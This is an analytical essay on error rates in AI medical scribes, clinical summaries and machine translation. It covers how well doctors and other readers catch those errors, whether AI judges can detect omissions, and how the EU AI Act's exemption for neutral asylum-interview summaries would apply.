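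Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied notes from real visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at a Californian health system used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts themselves. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the assessed drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, at least one error posed a serious risk of harm if left uncorrected. One of these errors was a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

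If that rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a serious error. The physicians could correct any errors they noticed, so far fewer may have reached patients' records. But the physicians usually assessed the drafts from memory a few hours after the visit, so they could easily have failed to notice that a draft omitted something they had forgotten themselves. The true rate in the drafts may therefore be higher.

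Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of 565 notes that AI scribes wrote about patients who were fictional or played by actors. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The scribes had no patient records to work from, which partly explains why they invented names and dates. Excluding those inventions, the figure falls to 24.8%.

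AI models did most of the checking in this study. One model proposed errors, then it and a second model from a different company tried to refute each proposal that seemed important. When the researchers told a model to refute findings wherever it reasonably could, it upheld 9.3% of a sample. It upheld 79% of the same findings under a more lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

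The strict standard probably excludes some real mistakes. Two clinicians, working separately, assessed samples without knowing what the models had decided. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors the models had upheld, but also thought all 13 rejected ones were real. Fox and colleagues point out that clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries vary so much partly because studies count different units. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, studies have reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate comes from Asgari and colleagues, who measured the percentage of sentences that contained hallucinations. The percentage of whole notes containing at least one would have been much higher.

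Doctors who use scribes also report frequent errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* presents a survey of 141 British GPs who were using the tools, 44% of whom found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. About half of the GPs described the errors as minor or insignificant. Many saw more mistakes when a relative or carer was in the room, or when the patient had a complicated history.

Annie's task, summarising letters, has had less testing than scribes. The closest test is *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), from Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. In it, 31 clinicians answered detailed questions about summaries of 30 discharge letters, which staff had adapted from real ones. They judged 78% of the items correct. Information was missing from 16% and invented in 3%. Medicines had the highest rate of invention, at 8%, though most of these cases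 concerned whether a patient had started, stopped or changed a drug. One summary listed vitamin D as "unchanged" after discharge because it was on the admission list, although it wasn't on the discharge list.

None of the summaries is reported to have replaced a patient's illness with a different one, as Annie's did. But 30 letters are too few to rule out an error that happens once in several thousand documents.

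### Ontario's approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes from 20 companies before approving the companies to sell them to doctors and clinics. It gave each company the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the evaluators' comments and found that all 20 scribes had made errors.

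Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information nobody had discussed, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found". A false statement that no masses were found could lead a later doctor to put off an examination. In at least one of the two tests, 17 scribes missed important details about the patient's mental health.

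The agency approved the scribes because accuracy was worth only 4% of the marks, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The companies also produced their notes without supervision. They had to promise not to edit the notes, but nothing prevented a company from running the recording through its scribe several times and submitting the best result.

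Two recordings are a very small test. All 12 wrong drugs could have come from a single name that was hard to hear, so the results don't show that 60% of scribes usually get prescriptions wrong. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the findings concerned scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better. This is a fair objection, but the commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026 still confused medicines. Falk also said that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors had guidelines for reviewing the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so.

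### Errors in notes that clinicians write

Medical records contained many mistakes before AI. In a Healthwatch England survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 23% of adults had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their records. Of those, 16% had found wrong information about medicines they had taken. These figures include only errors that patients noticed, and many patients had probably never read their full records.

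Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that notes written by people average at least one error and four omissions. With their best instructions, the AI notes had about 3.4 omissions each, 0.4 of them major. This suggests that a carefully designed system can produce notes that match ordinary human ones, at least on mock consultations. The comparison is indirect, because different reviewers may have counted omissions differently.

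Studies that compared AI and human notes of the same visits have mostly found the human notes better. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), raters who did not know whether a person or AI had written each note scored the human notes higher for all five visits. For a visit about chest pain, epocrates reports average scores of 42.2 for the human notes and 34.8 for the AI notes.

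Some of the test conditions were hard for the AI scribes. NEJM Clinician notes that people spoke with an accent in two of the visits, one recording was noisy, and masks muffled the voices in one visit. All of these conditions occur in real clinics. But the human note-takers worked from recordings, with no patient in front of them and perhaps no full waiting room outside, so a GP who writes up 30 patients at the end of the day may do worse than they did.

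Fox and colleagues mention that an AI scribe company compared its AI notes with physicians' notes for the same encounters. It found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The company had a commercial interest in a better result for its AI, which makes the gap more believable. The physicians' rate is surprising. Either physicians also record things that nobody said, or the reviewers counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations.

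AI has done better at summarising existing documents. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as medical experts' in 45% of comparisons and better in 36%. That is good evidence about typical summaries, but not about rare errors like Annie's.

AI also makes some mistakes that people almost never would. The cardiologists' scribe, working in Dutch, once turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care). It turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. These errors are easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice when a drug has been replaced by one with a similar name, a mistake that doctors and pharmacists also make.

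Doctors benefit considerably from AI summaries. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the specialists spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit in their first evaluation, and could look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Healthwatch England describes a study of nine London NHS services where AI scribes shortened appointments and allowed staff to see more patients. The man with the false diabetes diagnosis still wanted the NHS to keep using AI, with strict oversight.

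More appointments could prevent harm by letting doctors find illnesses earlier, but nobody has shown how many illnesses this would involve. The Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation quoted by Healthwatch England, says researchers have some idea of how much time AI scribes save but very little idea of what that time makes possible. Doctors also need to spend some of the saved time checking the notes. If they see an extra patient instead, they will have another draft to check and less time to check it.

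## Experiments on whether readers notice the errors

In the London diabetes case, a member of staff noticed that the AI summary was false but then saved it by accident. Other errors get through because the reviewer never notices them, and experiments point to three reasons. Some readers cannot check the output because they don't have the source or don't know its language. Some could check but don't, because they are short of time or trust the software. Others do check but miss the error because the text is fluent.

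A reminder to be careful may help a busy reader, but neither a reminder nor professional training helps someone who can't read the source. A kidney specialist who doesn't read Chinese can't tell whether a discharge sheet in Chinese says "stop taking" or "keep taking", even though she knows when the patient should stop the drug.

### Museum visitors reading translated Spanish

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, DC. In the fictional scenario, a Spanish speaker had lost something in the museum and described where she had been. For each of her four messages, visitors saw the Spanish and an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two photographs showed the place she described.

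The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. For some visitors the errors were clumsy English, for others they were changes of meaning that didn't affect the choice of photograph, and for others they were changes that pointed to the wrong photograph. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which fitted a photograph of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which fitted the other photograph, a wall of sticky notes.

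The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error, and misleading translations didn't make their choices less accurate. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. The 63 who knew no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers in an earlier trial had spotted the clumsy wording. Visitors with some or no Spanish chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. A police or immigration officer who knows a little Spanish may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one would hope.

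Visitors who knew less Spanish were less sure of their choices, so overconfidence doesn't explain these results. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translation because they didn't know what else to do. After losing a point because of a misleading translation, more of them tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't work without good Spanish. An asylum officer would presumably try harder than someone playing a museum game, but trying harder wouldn't make up for not knowing the language.

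Style also affected the visitors' trust. Translations that were clumsy but misled nobody made them about as reluctant to use the tool again as translations that had led them to choose the wrong photograph. The visitors found out after each choice whether they had been right, which an asylum officer rarely does.

### Doctors judging Chinese discharge instructions

The museum visitors, like an official who reads only the translation, didn't know what the original said. A doctor who hands out translated instructions knows what the original says but can't read the translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two aids for doctors in this position.

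The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese translations. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Bilingual physicians had already found that 15 translations conveyed the meaning correctly and 13 did not, and that nine posed at least a moderate clinical risk. The researchers had picked difficult sentences, so these figures don't show how often Google Translate makes such errors.

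All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, in which Google translated the Chinese back into English. The other 30 saw the result of quality estimation, which automatically scores how good a translation is likely to be without comparing it to a human translation. The researchers converted each score into one of three verdicts: the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of the meaning, or missed significant parts.

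They measured the physicians' decisions by accuracy weighted by confidence:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{100}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s\,\frac{c_s}{5}$$

Here *S* is the number of sentences, $d_s$ is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_s$ is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100. Quality estimation raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference, with averages of 7.9 before and 8.6 after.

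For the dangerous sentences, though, back-translation worked far better. The paper gives these examples:

| Instruction (shortened) | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, plus a week of clonazepam | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
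| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Don't drink or drive while taking Norco | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

A score doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the software rated two as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who reads that a translation keeps "most" of the meaning can't tell whether it has lost a polite phrase or a dose. A very small difference in score could also separate the best verdict from the worst, because the middle verdict covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1.

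Back-translation gives the physician an English text that she can judge using her medical knowledge. Even without knowing any Chinese, she can see that a garbled list of epilepsy drugs is dangerous.

But a back-translation has gone through the software twice, and the second pass can introduce an error that isn't in the Chinese. This may be why physicians with back-translations were worse than the other group at recognising good translations. Withholding a good translation can also harm the patient, who may go home with only the English.

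Back-translation can also hide an error. The epilepsy instruction described the clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning a short course to cover a gap in treatment. If software uses the Chinese word for a bridge over a river, the back-translation will probably say "bridge" again, and the physician will see the word she wrote. Newer models may hide more errors this way because they are better at turning an odd sentence into a sensible one. Asking for a literal back-translation would probably reveal more errors, though Mehandru and colleagues did not test this.

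The physicians had more confidence in quality estimation, although it caught fewer dangerous errors than back-translation. They rated their confidence in quality estimation at 2.6 out of 5 and in Google Translate, which produced the back-translations, at 1.6. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. The researchers had told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made the physicians more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

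### Four aids for people sharing Spanish translations

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids for judging translations, meant for people with no medical training. They analysed the answers of 72 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Half the translations were safe. Most of the others contained serious errors that researchers had inserted, including six changed meanings and two omissions.

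The participants judged each sentence without help and then again with one of the aids. Some saw coloured highlights on Spanish words that software had flagged as possible errors. Others got a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality, or a back-translation into English. The rest got a table of questions and answers. Software wrote the questions about the English sentence and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue. If "isolate for ten days" became "isolate for two days" in the Spanish, the answers to "How long should people isolate?" would differ.

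| Aid | Safe translations judged correctly | Unsafe translations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Highlighted Spanish words | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

The highlights helped least. One participant complained that knowing a Spanish word is wrong is pointless without knowing what the word means. The model's explanations helped people find bad translations, but they also led people to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, more often than any other aid did. People still rated the explanations and the question-and-answer table equally helpful.

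The table probably worked better than a plain back-translation because it pointed readers to particular facts. A changed number is easy to overlook when comparing two long English sentences, but hard to miss when two different answers appear side by side. However, the table's questions come from the original sentence, so they may not reveal something the translation added. The table also depends on back-translation and can repeat its errors.

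Even with the table, participants would have shared nearly a third of the unsafe translations. They would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of translations are unsafe. Suppose 50 translations in 1,000 are unsafe. At the rates above, people using the table would catch about 34 and let 16 through, but would also send about 144 good ones for review. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with roughly four in five of the translations they checked, and staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

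These aids are much less use to an asylum officer. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation doesn't suit someone who reads only the language of the translation. An officer with an English version of a Pashto statement couldn't read a back-translation into Pashto, but the applicant could. If the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we" had seen her English statement translated back into Pashto, she might have noticed the change before she filed it. Back-translation wouldn't have helped Carlos, who couldn't read. Neither experiment tested a low-resource language, for which both the translation and the back-translation are likely to be worse.

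### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient can usually read both the patient's message and the draft. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in this easier situation. Medical Economics describes the study in some detail in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

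Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 fictional patients, and could edit each one before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

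In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all. Five recognised the problem with the reply about the sick child, but with so few doctors, the true share who would do so could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

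The doctors had the patient's message in front of them, and any of them would know what diabetic ketoacidosis is. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word, which suggests that some of them barely checked it. But at least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Some of these doctors may only have added a greeting, but others had probably read the draft and found its diagnosis reasonable.

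Medical Economics lists several explanations from the study, including tiredness and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better software could lead reviewers to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment contained a planted error, and a doctor who sees one serious error in several hundred drafts has even less reason to expect one.

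After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. A tired doctor writing without an AI draft might also mistake a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. The study can't show whether the doctors would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves, because all 20 worked from AI drafts.

### Links to the source

Software can make checking quicker by linking each statement in a summary to its source passage. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no such links in the pilot, and some caseworkers complained about this. But people often ignore such links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of AI chat systems used references most often with ChatGPT, and even there they hovered over only about 22% and clicked on about 12%. They were satisfied even with systems whose references were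 less accurate. A caseworker deciding an asylum claim might click more often than these users did.

Part of the problem is that checking takes time. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) compares two ways of presenting sources for AI answers about scientific papers. One participant using the ordinary design spent 47 seconds on a single pass through the answer, a source document and a follow-up question to the chatbot. At that pace, checking each sentence in a 29-sentence medical note would take about 23 minutes, the same amount of time the Home Office's summaries saved per case. People opened the papers more often with the other design, which unfolds each citation step by step, so better design can encourage checking.

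Links can also make an answer look more trustworthy than it is. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were correct. Some answers had coloured highlights showing which facts in the question supported them. With highlights, the students decided about 15 seconds faster but were also more likely to believe an answer was right. The researchers still estimate that highlights improve accuracy over a whole set of questions, but in a hospital even a rare wrong answer may injure somebody.

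A reader who follows a link still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, whose citations lead to a source but don't show which parts of a summary are doubtful. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people complained less about passages that explained an answer than about ones that resembled search results. When the passages weren't good enough, they went back to searching the document for keywords.

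None of these studies planted omissions in a summary and counted how many of them readers found with and without links. Links would probably help very little, since an omitted fact has no link to follow. Keyword search has the same limitation, because a caseworker won't search for "soldiers" unless she already suspects the interview mentioned them.

### Making readers check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model into which researchers had injected plausible false information. One of their tasks was to summarise an article. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs without first making sure they understood the task. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. The more careful users understood the task first and examined the material more closely.

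Employers can require people to think before they accept an output, for example by making a doctor write down her own diagnosis before she sees the draft. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews research on AI-assisted decisions, reports that measures of this general kind can reduce over-reliance, while explanations that only look authoritative do not. It also reports that AI help makes people better at checking claims unless the AI is convincingly wrong, in which case it makes them worse. Forcing readers to check therefore helps mainly people who would otherwise not check, and is less certain to help someone who reads carefully and finds the false version believable.

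A list of error types may help readers notice errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a study in which academics assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. The answers often contained invented details of publications, but the academics rarely noticed. One noticed only because the software had got the academic's own name wrong. When the academics were given a list of error types, invented content was among the errors they found most often. Asylum caseworkers could use a similar list to check names, dates, places and threats against the interview transcript.

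Software can also mark passages that need checking, as long as it marks the right ones. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) includes a small test in which the researchers reversed half of the labels on 20 AI-written texts, so that the colours misled readers about which statements were reliable. Although the readers knew that the colours could be wrong, they answered 79% of questions correctly for the mislabelled texts, a lower share than for the correctly labelled ones. The two sets contained different texts, which may explain some of the difference.

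*CARE* (2026), the closest test on medical summaries, involved only three clinicians. They compared AI summaries with the original documents, marked any important sentences that were missing, and edited the summaries. For a random selection of the documents, software also flagged possible omissions and additions. The clinicians marked only 52% of the sentences that the software had flagged as missing. They may have overlooked the rest or decided the summary didn't need them. They rated the omission flags 3.5 for helpfulness, so they found the tool useful but not essential.

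### Whether AI can find what is missing

Hospitals could have a second AI model compare each AI-written note with its transcript, so that doctors need to look closely only at the notes it flags. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such AI judges detect omissions. They cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, so a judge that can't detect omissions would miss most errors.

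The researchers built pairs of clinical notes that were the same except for one error. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the transcript established, and in 202, one note contained added or altered content. They tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. A result of 0.5 means the judge did no better than guessing which note in a pair was worse. The eight versions' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

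In practice, a hospital has only one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, the version that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. The judge that Composo, the lead author's company, uses in its own work was little better than chance at detecting omissions. Its instructions had included the statement that "omissions are NOT errors". When the researchers instructed it to report omissions instead, its score on the pairs rose only from 0.518 to 0.556.

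Asking "Is anything missing?" gives the model no particular text to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check the note for them, and raised an alarm only if a critical fact was missing. The other put the whole procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason.

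| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a general prompt, averaged over eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict from a general prompt, averaged over eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps: list facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt: list facts and check them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions, including 59% of the critical ones, and cost less than five cents a note. But it produced only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the transcript to find what was missing. The separate steps caught 40% of the critical omissions and identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a doctor can check it in seconds. Physicians had the same problem with translation scores, which flagged a sentence without showing the mistake.

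Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. For example, a scribe might leave an abnormal finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the separate steps caught none. This kind of omission is often less serious, but a pharmacist who reads only the list of allergies could still miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere in the note.

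More computing power may not close the gap between finding omissions and finding additions. When the researchers gave general prompts more room to reason, most got better at finding omissions but improved even more at finding additions. The choice of model also matters, since an AI judge from another model family found about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. None of the thresholds from the experiment worked without adjustment on real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would need to test and adjust a checker on its own notes before relying on it.

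Other researchers are trying to find omissions by starting from the source. *OmitEHR* describes software that learned from clinicians' old summaries which sentences in a patient's record they usually include. It then lists the important sentences that a new AI summary doesn't cover. Clinicians confirmed more omissions from its lists than from those of a larger system built on language models, where they confirmed an average of 3.3 per summary. A version for asylum interviews would need a large collection of good human summaries, and would repeat any bad habits of the people who wrote them.

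The method that Karkehabadi and colleagues propose starts with a fact that somebody has picked out, changes it in the source, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here *X* is the original source, *X′* is the version with the changed fact, and $\ell$ is the average score the model gives to summary *S*. If a summary says that the applicant left because soldiers came to her house, changing the soldiers in the source to a letter should make that summary much less likely. If the summary says only that she left in March, the change should make little difference, which suggests that the summary omitted the soldiers.

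Automatic checkers would normally work alongside a human reviewer. In Biro's experiment, doctors caught roughly a third of the errors, and Fox and colleagues note that they did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes. If a doctor catches a proportion *h* of omissions and a checker independently catches a proportion *c*, the share that gets past both is

$$(1-h)(1-c)$$

If the doctor catches a third of omissions and the single prompt catches 36.9%, about 42% would still get through. The estimate is rough because the doctors were checking replies to patients rather than clinical notes, and because doctor and prompt may tend to miss the same omissions. It also assumes that the doctor acts on every correct warning and reads unflagged notes as carefully as before. If she takes the absence of a warning to mean that a note is complete, more omissions could get through than estimated.

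## The EU AI Act's exemption for translation and neutral summaries

The EU AI Act treats software that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk. But a provider can exempt a translation or summary tool from this category by showing that it only prepares material for the examination. Most of the Act's duties, including those on accuracy and human oversight, then no longer apply to the provider or the asylum office. The main protection against errors becomes the official who reads the output, and readers in the experiments above missed many errors.

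### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI in products that need an outside safety check under EU law. The second applies to AI covered by Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes law enforcement, asylum and the courts. Health care as such is not one of the eight, so a hospital's translation tool would be high-risk mainly under the product rule, if at all.

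Annex III lists specific high-risk uses within each area, and the list is exhaustive, so using a system in one of these areas does not by itself make it high-risk. For asylum, the most relevant entry is point 7(c), which covers systems that help public authorities, or private firms acting on their behalf, examine whether a person qualifies for asylum, a visa or a residence permit. It does not cover an app that the applicant or her lawyer uses.

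A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. The European Commission looks for this in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same model can therefore belong in different tiers if one company sells it for translating menus and another sells it for translating asylum interviews. The provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, and so before anyone has used it on a real case.

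The exemptions apply only to systems that meet one of the descriptions in Annex III. The Act therefore classifies systems first by setting, then exempts some because of the task they perform.

### The four exemptions

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, part of an online guide to its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, gives an asylum example of each.

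| Exemption | Example that can qualify | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Filing documents under fixed labels such as "medical records" | Ranking documents by importance, or omitting any |
| (b) Improving finished human work | Correcting the grammar of a completed decision | Adding legal or factual grounds, or reassessing credibility |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Analysing closed files for quality reports | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
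| (d) Preparatory task | Transcribing interviews, translating transcripts, writing neutral summaries | Adding elements absent from the applicant's statements, assessing credibility, or linking the statements to the law |

None of the exemptions is available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that summarises interviews processes personal data automatically, but its purpose is normally to report what the person said, not to evaluate her. If the tool also rated how reliable she seemed, it would be profiling her, and the provider could not claim any exemption.

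### Why a summary is an odd kind of preparation

Under Recital 53, a preparatory task must have very little influence on the assessment that follows. The recital's examples include indexing, searching and linking files. These tasks don't change the evidence, so a caseworker who opens an indexed file still finds the applicant's own words. But anyone who cannot read the original has to rely on the translation, and anyone short of time may read only the summary.

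The criterion in the general part of the draft does not suit summaries well. The European Commission writes there that an output meant to inform an official's assessment can be preparatory only if it is "a general input or factor", such as supplementary information. Its example is a tool that lists the legal provisions relevant to a decision. That tool can qualify because it does not analyse or evaluate the case at hand, whereas an interview summary is entirely about that case.

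The Commission also considers how close a task is to the final decision. There is a good case for treating a tool as preparatory if it summarises interviews months before anyone assesses them, but the case is weaker if the decision-maker reads the summary just before deciding. Caseworkers can use the UK Home Office's tool in this second way, although EU law does not govern it.

Point 7(c) also covers AI that helps authorities examine complaints about an asylum decision, if the complaint bears on the person's eligibility. The European Commission includes complaints about interpretation, presumably between languages, because interpretation can affect whether the procedure was fair. A machine that mistranslates the transcript can make a procedure unfair in the same way as an interpreter who mishears the applicant, which is in tension with the Act's exemption for translation.

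A provider could answer that the draft guidelines explicitly list neutral summaries, and that a specific example should outweigh general remarks. Most companies will probably read them that way. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Neutrality has to be measured

The fact that a system produces summaries does not show that they are neutral. To establish that, someone has to compare a good number of summaries with their transcripts and count the differences. The draft contains no method for doing this and no maximum error rate.

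It is also unclear whether a tool meant to be neutral keeps the exemption if it sometimes invents things. The exemption covers systems "intended" to produce neutral summaries. On one reading, a tool loses the exemption only if its provider designed it to add material, such as information about the applicant's home country. On that reading, a tool that accidentally made up an arrest would still be exempt.

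On a stricter reading, the tool loses the exemption once its summaries contain things the applicant never said. This reading fits the reason for the exemption better, because an invented arrest can affect the decision whether or not anybody intended it. But if a single addition were enough to lose the exemption, almost no language model would qualify, judging by the errors in AI-written medical notes.

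The first reading is probably closer to what the Commission meant, because the classification depends on intended purpose. Under that reading, two summarisers could both be exempt even if one made ten times as many serious errors as the other. A middle course would be to cap the rate of serious errors and have providers measure that rate separately for each language.

### The draft names additions but not omissions

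The file-sorting tool in the table may not omit any items, but the summary example has no such condition. Its first ground for losing the exemption is that the system adds elements "not contained in the applicant's statements".

A filing system can keep every document, but a summary that left nothing out would be as long as the transcript, so the Commission could not have applied the same condition to both. It could, however, have written that a summary must not omit important facts.

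The grounds in the summary example are not exhaustive, so an authority could still object to a summary with serious gaps, for instance by arguing that it isn't neutral if it drops the applicant's strongest evidence. But the draft applies these grounds to a system that "goes beyond" transcribing, translating and summarising, whereas a summary that leaves out a threat does less than it should.

Researchers who evaluate summaries often measure the two kinds of error separately, as precision and recall:

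$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{statements the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{important facts the summary includes}}{\text{all important facts in the source}}$$

If an interview contains 20 important facts and a summary reports six of them accurately and adds nothing, the summary has 100% precision and 30% recall. It would get full marks on a test that checks only for added information, and so would a summary that said only "The applicant left in March", if that were accurate.

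Such a test would even reward providers for leaving things out, because the easiest way to reduce additions is to write shorter summaries, which will usually omit more. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing something invented, a 30-sentence summary has a 45% chance of at least one addition ($1-0.98^{30}$), while a ten-sentence summary has an 18% chance.

Recall is harder to measure because someone must first decide which facts are important. In an asylum claim, that depends largely on the law, as the earlier example of the police visit to the mother's house shows. But a summariser that links the applicant's statements to the legal framework loses the exemption. A provider who wants summaries to include the facts that decide claims may therefore worry about telling the tool which facts to look for.

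The provider can partly avoid this by asking the model for every date, place, threat and injury, but not for their legal meaning. That would also make the summary easier to check. Somebody would still have to choose which kinds of detail to include.

In another example, the European Commission describes "neutral, non-prioritised summaries" of interviews, which fall outside the rules on lie detectors because they don't assess deception. A tool probably can't reduce 50 pages to two without giving some facts priority over others. "Non-prioritised" may only mean that the tool should not label some facts as more important. If so, the tool can still rank facts implicitly by leaving some out.

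### Limits on the exemption

The European Commission wants authorities to read all four exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Even a system that meets one of the conditions should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This gives a regulator good grounds to challenge a poor summariser, but the regulator would still have to show that the summaries materially influenced the outcome.

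A provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier just by requiring a person to check its output. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It is relevant only as evidence about the system's task, for example that the software only prepares a file. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would make little sense as a way to avoid those duties.

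This weakens a common argument for the low-risk label, that an official makes the decision. In discussing AI lie detectors at borders, the European Commission says the output may strongly influence the official who decides, because people rely too much on automated results. It does not make the same point about summaries, although an official has at least as much reason to trust a summary, because it looks like a record of what the applicant said, while a credibility score looks like a machine's opinion.

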